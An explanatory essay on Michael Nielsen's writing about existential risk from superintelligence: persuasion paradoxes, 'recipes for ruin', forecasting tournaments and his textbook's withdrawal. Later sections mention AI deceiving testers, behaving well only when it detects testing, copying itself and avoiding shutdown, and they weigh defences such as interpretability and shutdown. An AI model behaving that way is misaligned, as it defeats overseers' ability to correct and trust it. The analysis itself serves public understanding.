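# Michael Nielsen's 2023 notes on existential risk from artificial superintelligence

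## What did Nielsen write in 2023, and how have his views moved?

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI system that can quickly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The fear that such machines might destroy humanity is older than computers. Samuel Butler put an early version of it in his novel *Erewhon*, Alan Turing acknowledged it, and more recently the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell each wrote a book about it. In September 2023 the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen published a long essay on the subject, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He had set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the danger, but the work took several months, and at the end he was still frustrated at not knowing what to do.

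Nielsen worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the late 1990s, and he says he spent 2008 to 2012 as an advocate for open science. Between 2011 and 2015 he wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a free online textbook about the pattern-learning programs behind today's AI models. In a later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), he mentions that Chris Olah and Greg Brockman credit the book with helping to bring them into the field. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Brockman co-founded OpenAI. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. He remained close to people in the field, and in 2018 he was sharing a house with the researcher Alec Radford when Radford invented GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

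He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, whose motto, "The future, faster," suits his career. Two months after the essay, in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), he described the acceleration of science and technology as the central question in nearly all his creative work. ASI would accelerate both enormously, so worrying about it is uncomfortable for him. In the 2023 essay he wonders whether he has been "playing on the wrong team". He answered then that he had not, or not yet.

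An existential risk, which Nielsen shortens to "xrisk", is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. An AI system's capabilities are what it is able to do, such as write a computer virus. Alignment work is the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, which includes whether a model that can write a virus will do so for any stranger who asks. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Developers use RLHF, among other things, to give a model guardrails, which are trained or added limits that make it refuse harmful requests.

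Nielsen's definition of ASI is also limited to tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already near the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe is therefore excluded, and poetry is a borderline case.

### The 2023 essay

Nielsen posted the notes on 18 September 2023 and made minor revisions ten days later. He wrote them as an imagined interview, with blunt questions from an unnamed interviewer based on many real conversations. He had first struggled with a more conventional form, but gave it up because he thinks essays and papers imply more confidence than most discussions of ASI warrant. He doubted that his arguments for the risk would change anyone's mind, and he expected many of the people he thanks at the end to disagree with him, "perhaps vociferously".

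The main claims are these:

- Deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves helpful and harmful ends alike, so the medical and material advances that ASI brings will come with new means of destruction.
- Nobody should expect a decisive argument for or against existential risk from ASI, for three reasons that he calls persuasion paradoxes.
- There may be "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap ways to end humanity, and a near-future ASI may be able to find them.
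- Alignment work on real products makes them more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and so hastens ASI, which leaves a worried researcher in a dilemma about whether to do it.
- Guardrails are easy to remove, and the ideas behind one company's safe system will help other people to build unsafe ones.
- Open-source AI may spread power in a healthy way for a while, but in the long run the trouble is too much power in human hands, and wider access makes that worse.
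- ASI will speed up science most where accurate theories already exist, and least where progress waits on observation, as in medicine, because no amount of thought could reveal the accidents of evolution that made the human body what it is.

Nielsen wrote in 2023 that there is an existential risk from ASI. He had no strong feelings about the size of the risk, except that it was large enough to take very seriously. He believed humanity could build ASI and likely would within three decades, "perhaps much sooner", unless there was a disaster or a major effort to slow down. He also thought ASI would probably do tremendous good, on the scale of the polio vaccine or larger, and conceded that if people like him were wrong to worry, humanity could lose a great deal by slowing AI down.

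### Why he gives no "probability of doom"

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for a "probability of doom", a personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. When the questioner asks for his, Nielsen declines because he thinks the outcome depends on choices people can still make. Some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades, even without ASI, since nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could probably cause it. Other choices would make doom extremely unlikely. He had begun to feel frustrated when people at AI companies quoted the figure fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no effect on it. He calls the phrase a "conceptual hazard", a concept that can mislead people simply by being used. He suspects that it works mainly as marketing, because when a respected person gives a high or low number, other people stop to ask why.

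The complaint about fatalism is fair, but one can still give numbers by stating the conditions they depend on, as Nielsen does in a footnote. There he makes the same complaint about the question "How long to ASI?", which he compares to small talk about the weather, but he still answers it. He thinks ASI is plausibly a few years to a few decades away if attitudes among the technocratic class do not change much, no AI-oriented country adopts especially restrictive policies, and no major war or other disaster occurs.

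A forecaster could give one probability of doom if the companies carry on as they are and another if governments slow them down. The difference would be an estimate of how much that choice matters, which is what Nielsen wants people to think about. In 2026 he made a comparison of this kind, 10% against 9%, when he examined the case for taking a job at an AI company.

Even an unconditional figure can make sense for somebody who has no influence on the outcome. Someone thinking of buying a house below a dam has to guess whether the dam's owners will maintain it, and the guess is meaningful even though the owners are free to choose. If the owners themselves discussed the odds of collapse with the same detachment, the neighbours would have reason to be angry. Nielsen's objection is strongest against people who, like the owners, can influence the outcome, and those are the people who provoked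 it.

### From the 1980s to GPT-4

Nielsen says he began to worry about ASI, in a "very lowkey" way, as a teenager in the 1980s. He also worried about acid rain, the ozone hole, peak oil and overpopulation. At about fourteen, after reading *The Cold and the Dark*, a book on the consequences of large-scale nuclear war, he came to think such a war was likely. Many of his teachers were pessimists, and he absorbed some of their pessimism.

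In his twenties he noticed that many of the direst predictions had not come true. The Montreal Protocol had largely addressed the ozone hole. (This example is mixed, since governments signed the treaty because people had taken the alarm seriously.) Urbanisation, birth control and better food production have since mostly defused the "population bomb" of the 1970s, and many people now worry about a shrinking population. He came to see a kind of hubris in pessimism, because it is easy to confuse "my friends and I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". For decades he put the worry about ASI aside, hoping that unforeseen progress would make it obsolete too.

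Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 stunned him. He wrote that GPT-4 was well short of ASI, but that the problem he had hoped to see solved now seemed to be "getting rapidly worse".

Nielsen wrote in 2023 that the only recent change in his concern about ASI was its urgency, and his history mostly supports this. In *Which Future?* he recalls that even while the AI work of the late 2010s excited him, he kept feeling that its long-run effects "might well be terrible", and that he could not work effectively on something he had such mixed feelings about. But he adds that existential risk was not his only reason for leaving neural networks in 2015, and that he then thought it was probably quite some way off. The textbook he finished that year is the best evidence of his views at the time, since everything else is recollection. He describes it as discussing ASI briefly and mentioning the risk only in passing,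 so his worry seems to have been low-key. GPT-4 undermined both his sense of how much time was left and his hope that somebody would quietly solve the problem in the meantime.

### After 2023

Nielsen lists ten pieces of his own on existential risk between August 2023 and February 2026. Two of the later ones, and one act, mark the main steps since the essay:

- On 18 April 2025 he published the text of a talk, *ASI existential risk*, in which he located the fundamental danger in the raw power that ASI will confer, whether or not a "rogue" system escapes human control.
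- On 17 February 2026 he published *Which Future?*, in which he argued that safety depends above all on securing the world outside the AI systems, and that aligning the systems themselves is a subsidiary task.
- On 27 November 2026 he withdrew his neural networks textbook.

Little of this was new. In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Nielsen had already wished for more attention to human misuse of AI and less to malevolent takeover. But he came to put more weight on recipes for ruin. In 2023 he called them "just one lens on the problem"; by February 2026 their discovery was what concerned him most about ASI.

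Nielsen's tone towards the people building AI changed more than his theory did. In 2023 he wrote that most of the people he knew who were working towards ASI wanted a healthier, safer and more just world. As late as February 2026 he admitted that he was still tempted to join them, since he would enjoy the work, it would pay well, and it might be the only way to reach a good future. Nine months later he accused the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, of "knowingly endangering all of humanity".

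### The withdrawal of the textbook

The accusation comes from the signed note that has replaced the chapters of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* on the textbook's site (Nielsen, 2026). Nielsen begins with what he expected while writing the book. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was many decades away if it came from neural networks, and that it would bring remarkable benefits. He also foresaw serious challenges, but believed that people would probably deal with them as the capabilities developed, as they had with other technologies.

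Nielsen now thinks he was wrong about the timing. He writes that the systems "have raced ahead much faster than I expected" and that the labs' "extraordinarily reckless" behaviour has left humanity far too little time to respond. In a footnote to the note, reported by Winer (2026) in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*, he explains that he underestimated the money that would flow into AI by "a factor of perhaps 1,000", and estimates that this money brought powerful AI "perhaps 15 to 20 years forward".

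That is a large correction, but it does not by itself mean that AGI is already here. If "many decades" meant forty years from 2015, a shift of 15 to 20 years moves the date from 2055 to between 2035 and 2040, well inside the range he gave in 2023. The correction does more to weaken the original expectation that capabilities and remedies would arrive together. Remedies such as treaties and safety codes have taken decades of work, and more investment cannot produce them a thousand times faster.

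Nielsen says he removed the book because he does not wish to help, "even in a very small way", to train people who will contribute to the labs' work. According to Winer, Nielsen deleted the book's code from GitHub, the site where programmers share their work, on the same day.

Taking the book down has almost no practical effect. Other users had already made 7,118 copies of the code, and the book's licence allows anyone to share the text for noncommercial purposes. Faisal (2026), in *Michael Nielsen Takes Down His Free Deep Learning Textbook*, mentions a mirror on the LibreTexts site and archived snapshots from mid-November. He also reports that some readers on the forum Hacker News saw a principled warning, while others argued that losing a decade-old introduction hurts people teaching themselves far more than it slows any lab. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael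 Nielsen’s Future*, sympathises with Nielsen's diagnosis but calls the gesture "a bit late in the day". That seems right, because if the book ever made a difference to the frontier labs, it probably did so when Olah and Brockman read it.

Nielsen claims only that the removal was a small refusal, but a passage in *Which Future?* suggests why he might still think it worthwhile. One of his heroes is Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing an atomic bomb. Nielsen writes that Rotblat knew leaving would not change whether the Allies built or used the bomb. He wonders how the decision affected Rotblat himself, who co-founded the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety in the 1950s and so helped prepare the nuclear treaties. He compares Rotblat with another of his heroes, the physicist John Wheeler, whose brother died in the war in 1944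 and who regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner. Nielsen believes Rotblat was right but says he is not completely certain.

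## Why does he find the arguments so hard to settle?

In the 2023 notes, Nielsen asks readers to imagine that physicists had split into two tribes, one that believed in time dilation and one that did not. He thinks AI experts are in roughly that position on existential risk. Time dilation is the effect by which a moving clock runs slow compared with a stationary one. Physicists settled the matter long ago, and today only cranks dispute it. As a teenager, Nielsen recoiled from the theory of relativity because time dilation seemed "obviously wrong" to him. He changed his mind because he could not explain a great many facts without it.

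Nielsen observes that people in the debate change their minds about small things but seldom about how large the risk is. On that question they mostly fall back on "vibe and tribe". Someone who starts with the intuition that there is very little risk is likely to be swayed only by friends, and so is someone who starts out worried. In a footnote he allows that concern often grows gradually, but he attributes this to the danger becoming more concrete rather than to decisive evidence. His own alarm at GPT-4 fits this description.

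Nielsen at first blamed poor work, "rather snottily" by his own account. He later decided that the problem is extremely hard, and compared it to the old dispute over what happens when someone measures a quantum system, where very able people have made little progress. That comparison is closer than time dilation because anyone with good enough clocks can test relativity, while nobody can yet run an experiment on an ASI.

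He does not think the sceptics have argued any better. He looked for a book as deep as Bostrom's or Russell's arguing that the dangers of ASI are ordinary ones that humanity knows how to handle, and was surprised not to find one. He recommends three short pieces, one by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one by Katja Grace and one by David Krueger, but says that rebuttals are often "mere proof by ridicule". He attributes the weakness on both sides to three obstacles, the persuasion paradoxes.

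### A detailed path to extinction would be dangerous

The most direct way to argue that ASI could end humanity is to describe the steps, but the more concrete they are, the more they help anyone who wants to carry them out. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Working instructions for building one cheaply would be far more persuasive than saying that an ASI might find such instructions, but publishing them would create the risk they were meant to demonstrate. Partial progress, such as a proof that antimatter is a little easier to make than people had thought, would also add to the risk. So responsible people argue vaguely, and critics dismiss them for it. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that the "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He understands the frustration, but calls the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

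This reasoning applies well to recipes for destruction and much less well to evidence about how AI systems behave. Showing that a model deceives its testers does not tell anyone how to build a weapon. Such evidence matters most to the fear of loss of control, in which an ASI pursues its own goals and people can no longer stop or correct it. Researchers can publish most of this evidence safely, so a sceptic is entitled to ask for it, but not for a working plan for a plague.

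### A convincing warning would change the outcome

Nielsen argues that the stronger the case for a catastrophe, the more people generally do to avert it. If someone had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. He also cites renewable energy, which had recently been growing by about 15% a year, partly because people feared climate change, while fossil fuels grew by a few percent at most.

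Nielsen says that arguments for existential risk can both create it and avert it, because what people do depends on what they understand. The antimatter instructions, for example, would give people who want to do harm a new means of doing it, and would also give people who want to prevent harm a new reason to act. The result would depend on who acted faster.

The difficulty is mostly in confirming afterwards that a warning was right. If an engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries and the council bans lorries, the bridge stands and nobody sees the calculation confirmed. But the calculation is no less sound for that, and other engineers could have checked it before the ban. A warning about ASI can be conditional in the same way, and people can judge its reasoning while there is still time to act. Strong warnings also don't always succeed. In Nielsen's own example,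 fossil fuel use was still growing.

### People cannot describe a plan that only an ASI could devise

By definition, any path to extinction that people can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have a similar problem writing characters much cleverer than themselves, which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described as "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen thinks people can still predict some things about an ASI, because it would have limits. It could not break the laws of physics, and it probably could not solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given computer program will ever stop.

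A critic can dismiss any concrete scenario as something people could do without ASI, and any other scenario as magic. One argument avoids both replies. An ASI could do whatever people can describe, probably faster and in many copies at once. If some of those things are bad enough, nobody needs to guess what else an ASI could do. This sets a minimum for an ASI's abilities but not for the danger, since the defenders might have ASI too. People can also foresee a result without knowing how it will come about, as a beginner playing a grandmaster can expect to lose without predicting any of the moves.

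### Do the paradoxes protect the claim from refutation?

Nielsen says that the paradoxes hold whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", and that they also hamper the case against the risk. Nobody can rule out a plan they are unable to conceive, for example. He writes in a footnote that the lack of a detailed scenario is a reasonable ground for doubt about meteor strikes or natural pandemics. It is a weaker ground with ASI, because worried people have good reason to keep the details to themselves. He thinks a milder version of this applies to warnings that change behaviour, perhaps because a persuasive case for safety could make people careless.

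All this lets a believer explain away the missing scenario, the missing catastrophe and the missing explanation. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has worked out a convincing path to extinction. If people who had one would publish it nine times in ten, their silence should lower the sceptic's estimate to about 2%, which is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80). If they would publish it only one time in ten, silence should lower the estimate to about 18%. Secrecy makes silence weak evidence against the claim, but silence never raises the estimate above 20%, whatever the chance of publication.

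So the paradoxes can excuse a weak argument, but they don't make it any stronger. Nielsen could accept this, since he uses them to explain why the arguments on both sides "aren't very good". He could add that parts of his case can be tested against ordinary evidence. If guardrails held for years against determined attackers, or if AI turned out to be little help in research, he would have less reason to worry. The possibility of an undiscovered recipe for ruin is the part that is hard to refute, because no search could show that none exists.

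### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the affected algorithms, and said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

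Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates. Both also brought forward their move to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

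Nobody has suggested that this could end humanity, and the companies and Whitehouse all said there was no immediate threat to the public. But the companies had the problem Nielsen describes, because the best proof that a code is broken is a working attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written in July about earlier discoveries, including an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Green wrote that the discoverers of such an attack can prove it works by sending out the attack code and letting anyone check that it recovers keys and signs messages. If the scheme were already in wide use, the same code would let anyone forge signatures.

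The companies got around this by showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that "we were briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. Outsiders therefore didn't have to rely only on the word of two companies that sell AI. But the secrecy was incomplete, because other researchers can infer from even a bare warning that there is something to find. Prince went further and advised people to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of cryptography.

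Confidential checking also has limits. Green notes that subtler attacks are harder to verify, since even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The checkers must therefore be both trusted and expert. The public also can't tell how worried to be. Britain's agency kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move to the replacement standards by the end of 2030, while the companies that found the weaknesses gave themselves until mid-2027. In this case a defence already existed, because the replacement standards rest on different mathematics. There might be no such defence against a recipe for ruin, and each extra checker would be another person who knew the recipe.

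The accuracy of the warning will also be hard to judge. If organisations change their encryption in time, nothing dramatic will happen, and some people will conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

Nielsen faced a smaller version of the same choice in 2026. *Which Future?* began as a talk with a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. He cut that section from the published text because he saw no good reason to collect the material in one place, even though it was all public knowledge. Readers therefore have to judge the argument without an example that the talk's audience heard. Nielsen remarks that critics can call such a discussion too vague if it leaves the details out and irresponsible if it includes them.

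### What happens when people argue at length

Nielsen based his claim that people rarely change their minds about the risk on impressions from conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested a similar claim. One test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, and then debated in mixed groups and forecast again. The institute says in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that it designed the process to encourage accurate predictions and written reasons that improved other people's predictions.

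The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after four months. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster 9%. For human extinction, which has no precedent, the figures were 6% and 1%, a proportionally larger gap. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

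In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives these median estimates:

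| Chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem, because the institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well. One reader of the results objected, however, that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

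The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of such abilities, which researchers can publish without giving anyone a weapon. So the danger of publishing detail explains only part of this disagreement. It matters more for the development of lethal technologies, another subject high on the sceptics' list.

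Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar, with the worried group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics 30% to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a major fall in population and widespread misery.

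Nielsen's remark about tribes also has some support. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This can be rational, since a well-informed friend's change of mind is evidence. But the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and it found the worried ones through Open Philanthropy, its funder, and through the effective altruism movement. The result shows how hard it is to change committed people's minds, but it is weak evidence about undecided people.

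The percentages themselves deserve caution. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

Nor does either side have a clearly better forecasting record. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI on one question, giving a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That is a reason to distrust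 their predictions of how soon AI will advance, but it does not show that capable AI will be deadly.

Scientists in other fields are often stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in such collaborations. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. The AI debate looks less peculiar compared with these results than it does compared with time dilation.

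### Thresholds for conviction

In 2023 Nielsen listed power and self-interest among the things that decide people's positions. By April 2025 he thought it "too glib" to explain the split that way, because many worried people had given up fortunes they could have made by building ASI, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anybody. He still believed that money and status make optimism attractive, but he now attributed the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in assumptions, including how much evidence people need and how far they trust toy models, which are deliberately simplified pictures of how something works. The forecasters fit this account well. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, and the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

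Nielsen thinks the study of ASI is still at the toy-model stage, and he compares it to climate science in the early twentieth century. Svante Arrhenius had calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth substantially. Knut Ångström thought it would make little difference, because the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could. Both were leading scientists, and they disagreed because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came in the 1980s and 1990s.

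The history shows that able people can disagree for decades about a real danger, but not that ASI is one. Nielsen could have chosen the population bomb as his example, and those fears were mostly wrong. He also points out that ASI is a harder case than climate, because detailed physical models can plausibly predict the climate, while an ASI might act in some decisive way that nobody can foresee.

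In a footnote, Nielsen describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks it extremely unlikely that the world contains a recipe for ruin. Nielsen thinks it likely, and neither could prove their case. He expects them to find out who was right when ASI arrives, and he hopes to be the one who is shocked.

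## Could a cheap way to cause mass destruction exist, and could a superintelligence find it?

Nielsen and his correspondent could not agree about the "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap method by which a few ordinary people could end humanity or do world-changing damage. Nobody knows of one. To explore whether one could exist, Nielsen asks readers of the 2023 notes to set AI aside and imagine an all-knowing oracle. They could ask it, for instance, whether a bright teenager with $10,000, a month and easy instructions could, without arousing suspicion, build a device that destroys the world.

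Nielsen begins with an all-knowing oracle because arguments about ASI tend to stall on what the machine could do. One person says it would have godlike powers, another says it never will, and they don't get as far as discussing whether a cheap recipe for mass destruction exists. The oracle is assumed to know everything, so its answer depends only on the physical world and today's technology. Someone who is sure the answer is no doesn't need a view about AI, but anyone who thinks it might be yes has to consider whether an ASI could discover the recipe.

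Some of the questions are hard even for specialists. Nielsen asked on Twitter what would happen if somebody fired an electron with an energy of 10^60 electronvolts at the Earth, and the physicists who replied disagreed. A good answer may require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

Physics alone does not settle the question either, as Nielsen acknowledged in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). A disease can devastate one population but hardly affect another that is immune. The order of inventions also matters, since a missile is less dangerous to a country that already has a working shield. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen therefore singled out "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether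 it is vulnerable.

### Ice-9, oxygen and fire

Nielsen uses Ice-9, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, as a counterexample to the common intuition that enormous destruction needs an enormous input of energy. Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so one crystal is enough to freeze the oceans. The crystal supplies almost no energy and only starts a rearrangement of matter into another form with similar energy.

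Nielsen has sometimes heard the reply that if Ice-9 were possible, the sea would have produced it by chance long ago. He accepts this as a reason not to expect it by accident. But only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules arise by chance, and somebody who understands water can aim for a particular one. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so nobody should expect to shuffle one into sequence, yet a child can sort it in a few minutes. The reply is therefore a reason to doubt recipes simple enough to have arisen by chance, but a much weaker reason to doubt designed ones. None of this is evidence that Ice-9 is possible, and Nielsen does not suggest that it is.

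Something a little like it has happened, though. About 2.4 billion years ago, when the atmosphere held only traces of oxygen, some cyanobacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis, which releases oxygen. They very likely poisoned so much other life that they caused a mass extinction. This shows that something microscopic can transform a planet by copying itself. But it took far longer than Vonnegut's crystal would have, and it doesn't show that anyone could design an equivalent that worked within a human lifetime.

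Nielsen's favourite example is fire. He says a description of it would sound ludicrous to someone who had never seen it, because fire feeds itself, moves very fast and can destroy an area the size of a country. If the air contained much more oxygen, fire might be a recipe for ruin. He says it is mostly chance that it isn't, but corrects this in a footnote, because people probably would not exist on a planet where enormous firestorms were common. The same point makes humanity's long record of survival less reassuring.

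He pairs this with an imaginary planet that has almost no free oxygen and is covered in flammable metal dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd to them until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. They could then easily burn the planet's whole surface. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only needs to be roughly right to show that a civilisation could live with a recipe for ruin without suspecting it.

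Fire on Earth shows how lopsided attack and defence can be. A match costs about a cent. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that in 2014 Americans spent $273 billion on protection against fire and lost another $55 billion to it, together about 1.9% of GDP. That is roughly five dollars spent on protection for every dollar lost. But the same figures also show that a society can live with a cheap, destructive technology and mostly prosper, and Nielsen uses fire to make that point too in *Which Future?* People make the world around the match safer, with fire-resistant materials, detectors, building codes and fire brigades, instead of trying to put guardrails on matches.

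These examples concern what is conceivable. To judge what is likely, Nielsen relies on the intuition of scientists with a long view of technology, quite a few of whom find recipes for ruin plausible. They know how often matter has surprised people. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Such surprises are a good reason to distrust confident denials, but they are weaker evidence that recipes for ruin exist, because the history of science mostly records the surprises that turned out to be real and not those, like perpetual motion machines, that turned out to be impossible.

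### How this differs from Bostrom's hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no global authority can reliably solve shared problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

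This idea is broader than Nielsen's in two respects. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He also does not require the technology to be cheap or easy to use. One of his examples is a weapon that only great powers can afford but that gives them a strong reason to strike first. Another is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one, in which billions of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. Only his "easy nukes" case, an imagined history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with common materials, closely resembles a recipe for ruin.

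Nielsen is not always careful about the difference. In the 2025 talk he equated the existence of a recipe with Bostrom's hypothesis, then explained in a postscript that his own version was "slightly different and more extreme". The postscript also overstates Bostrom's hypothesis by describing the technology as one that inevitably ends humanity. The distinction affects what counts as evidence. The Cold War's near misses are a reason to take Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, but they involved arsenals that cost governments fortunes, so they provide almost no evidence about what a teenager could do with $10,000. Bostrom leaves his hypothesis open, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

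### Does it matter who holds the power?

Most discussion of existential risk from ASI has concerned loss of control. Nielsen sees this as part of a wider problem, that nature may contain destructive powers that are easy to develop and too hard to defend against. He writes in the note that replaced his textbook that it "doesn't matter" whether humans or out-of-control machines wield them. His reasoning, already in a footnote to the 2023 essay, is that if a hostile ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably use the same capability or a similar one to do great damage. Someone who finds a machine rebellion far-fetched still has reason to worry about what a cult or a dictator could do with a machine that follows orders. Machines that replaced humanity would also have to protect themselves against the same technologies.

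This argument is persuasive about where the danger comes from but less so about what to do. A recipe for mass destruction does nothing by itself, whereas an ASI with its own goals might look for gaps in our defences, and might behave well under testing because it had worked out that it was being tested. Defences against such an ASI include examining its internal workings, limiting its access to other computers and keeping a reliable way to shut it down. None of these would stop a person who already had a recipe. Controls on dangerous materials might stop that person, but they could fail against an ASI able to recruit or deceive many people at once.

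Human enemies also plan and deceive, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an ASI could copy itself, and if it turned on its owners, they would lose the tool they relied on for defence. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raises a related objection. If a single ASI will dominate the world, its goals will determine nearly everything, so the aim has to be to align it. Nielsen answers that he never denied alignment was a goal, only that it was the primary one. That answer works if several ASIs share the world. But if Byrnes is right that one may dominate, loss of control deserves separate treatment, even if it shares an origin with other dangers.

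### Four hopes

Nielsen's 2023 notes list four hopes for avoiding a catastrophe from recipes for ruin: that no such recipe exists, that an ASI couldn't find one, that the ASI's guardrails would keep it from people, and that nobody able to use it would want to. He has "strong doubts" about all four, but any one of them would be enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe.

The hope about motives sounds the most natural, since almost nobody wants to end the world, but it weakens as more people gain access to a recipe. To illustrate with invented numbers, which are not Nielsen's, suppose each person with access has a one in ten million chance of ever using the recipe. The chance that at least one person uses it is about 0.01% if 1,000 people have access, and about 63% if ten million do, or 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000.

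The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they share grievances, join the same movements and copy each other. If users therefore come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower than 63% for the same average number of users, though an attack would also be more likely to have imitators. Policing could make each person less likely to attack, and some attempts would fail. Even so, a level of restraint that seems excellent in one person may be inadequate across a large population. Bostrom makes the same argument in words, listing extortion, revenge, delusion and curiosity among the possible motives.

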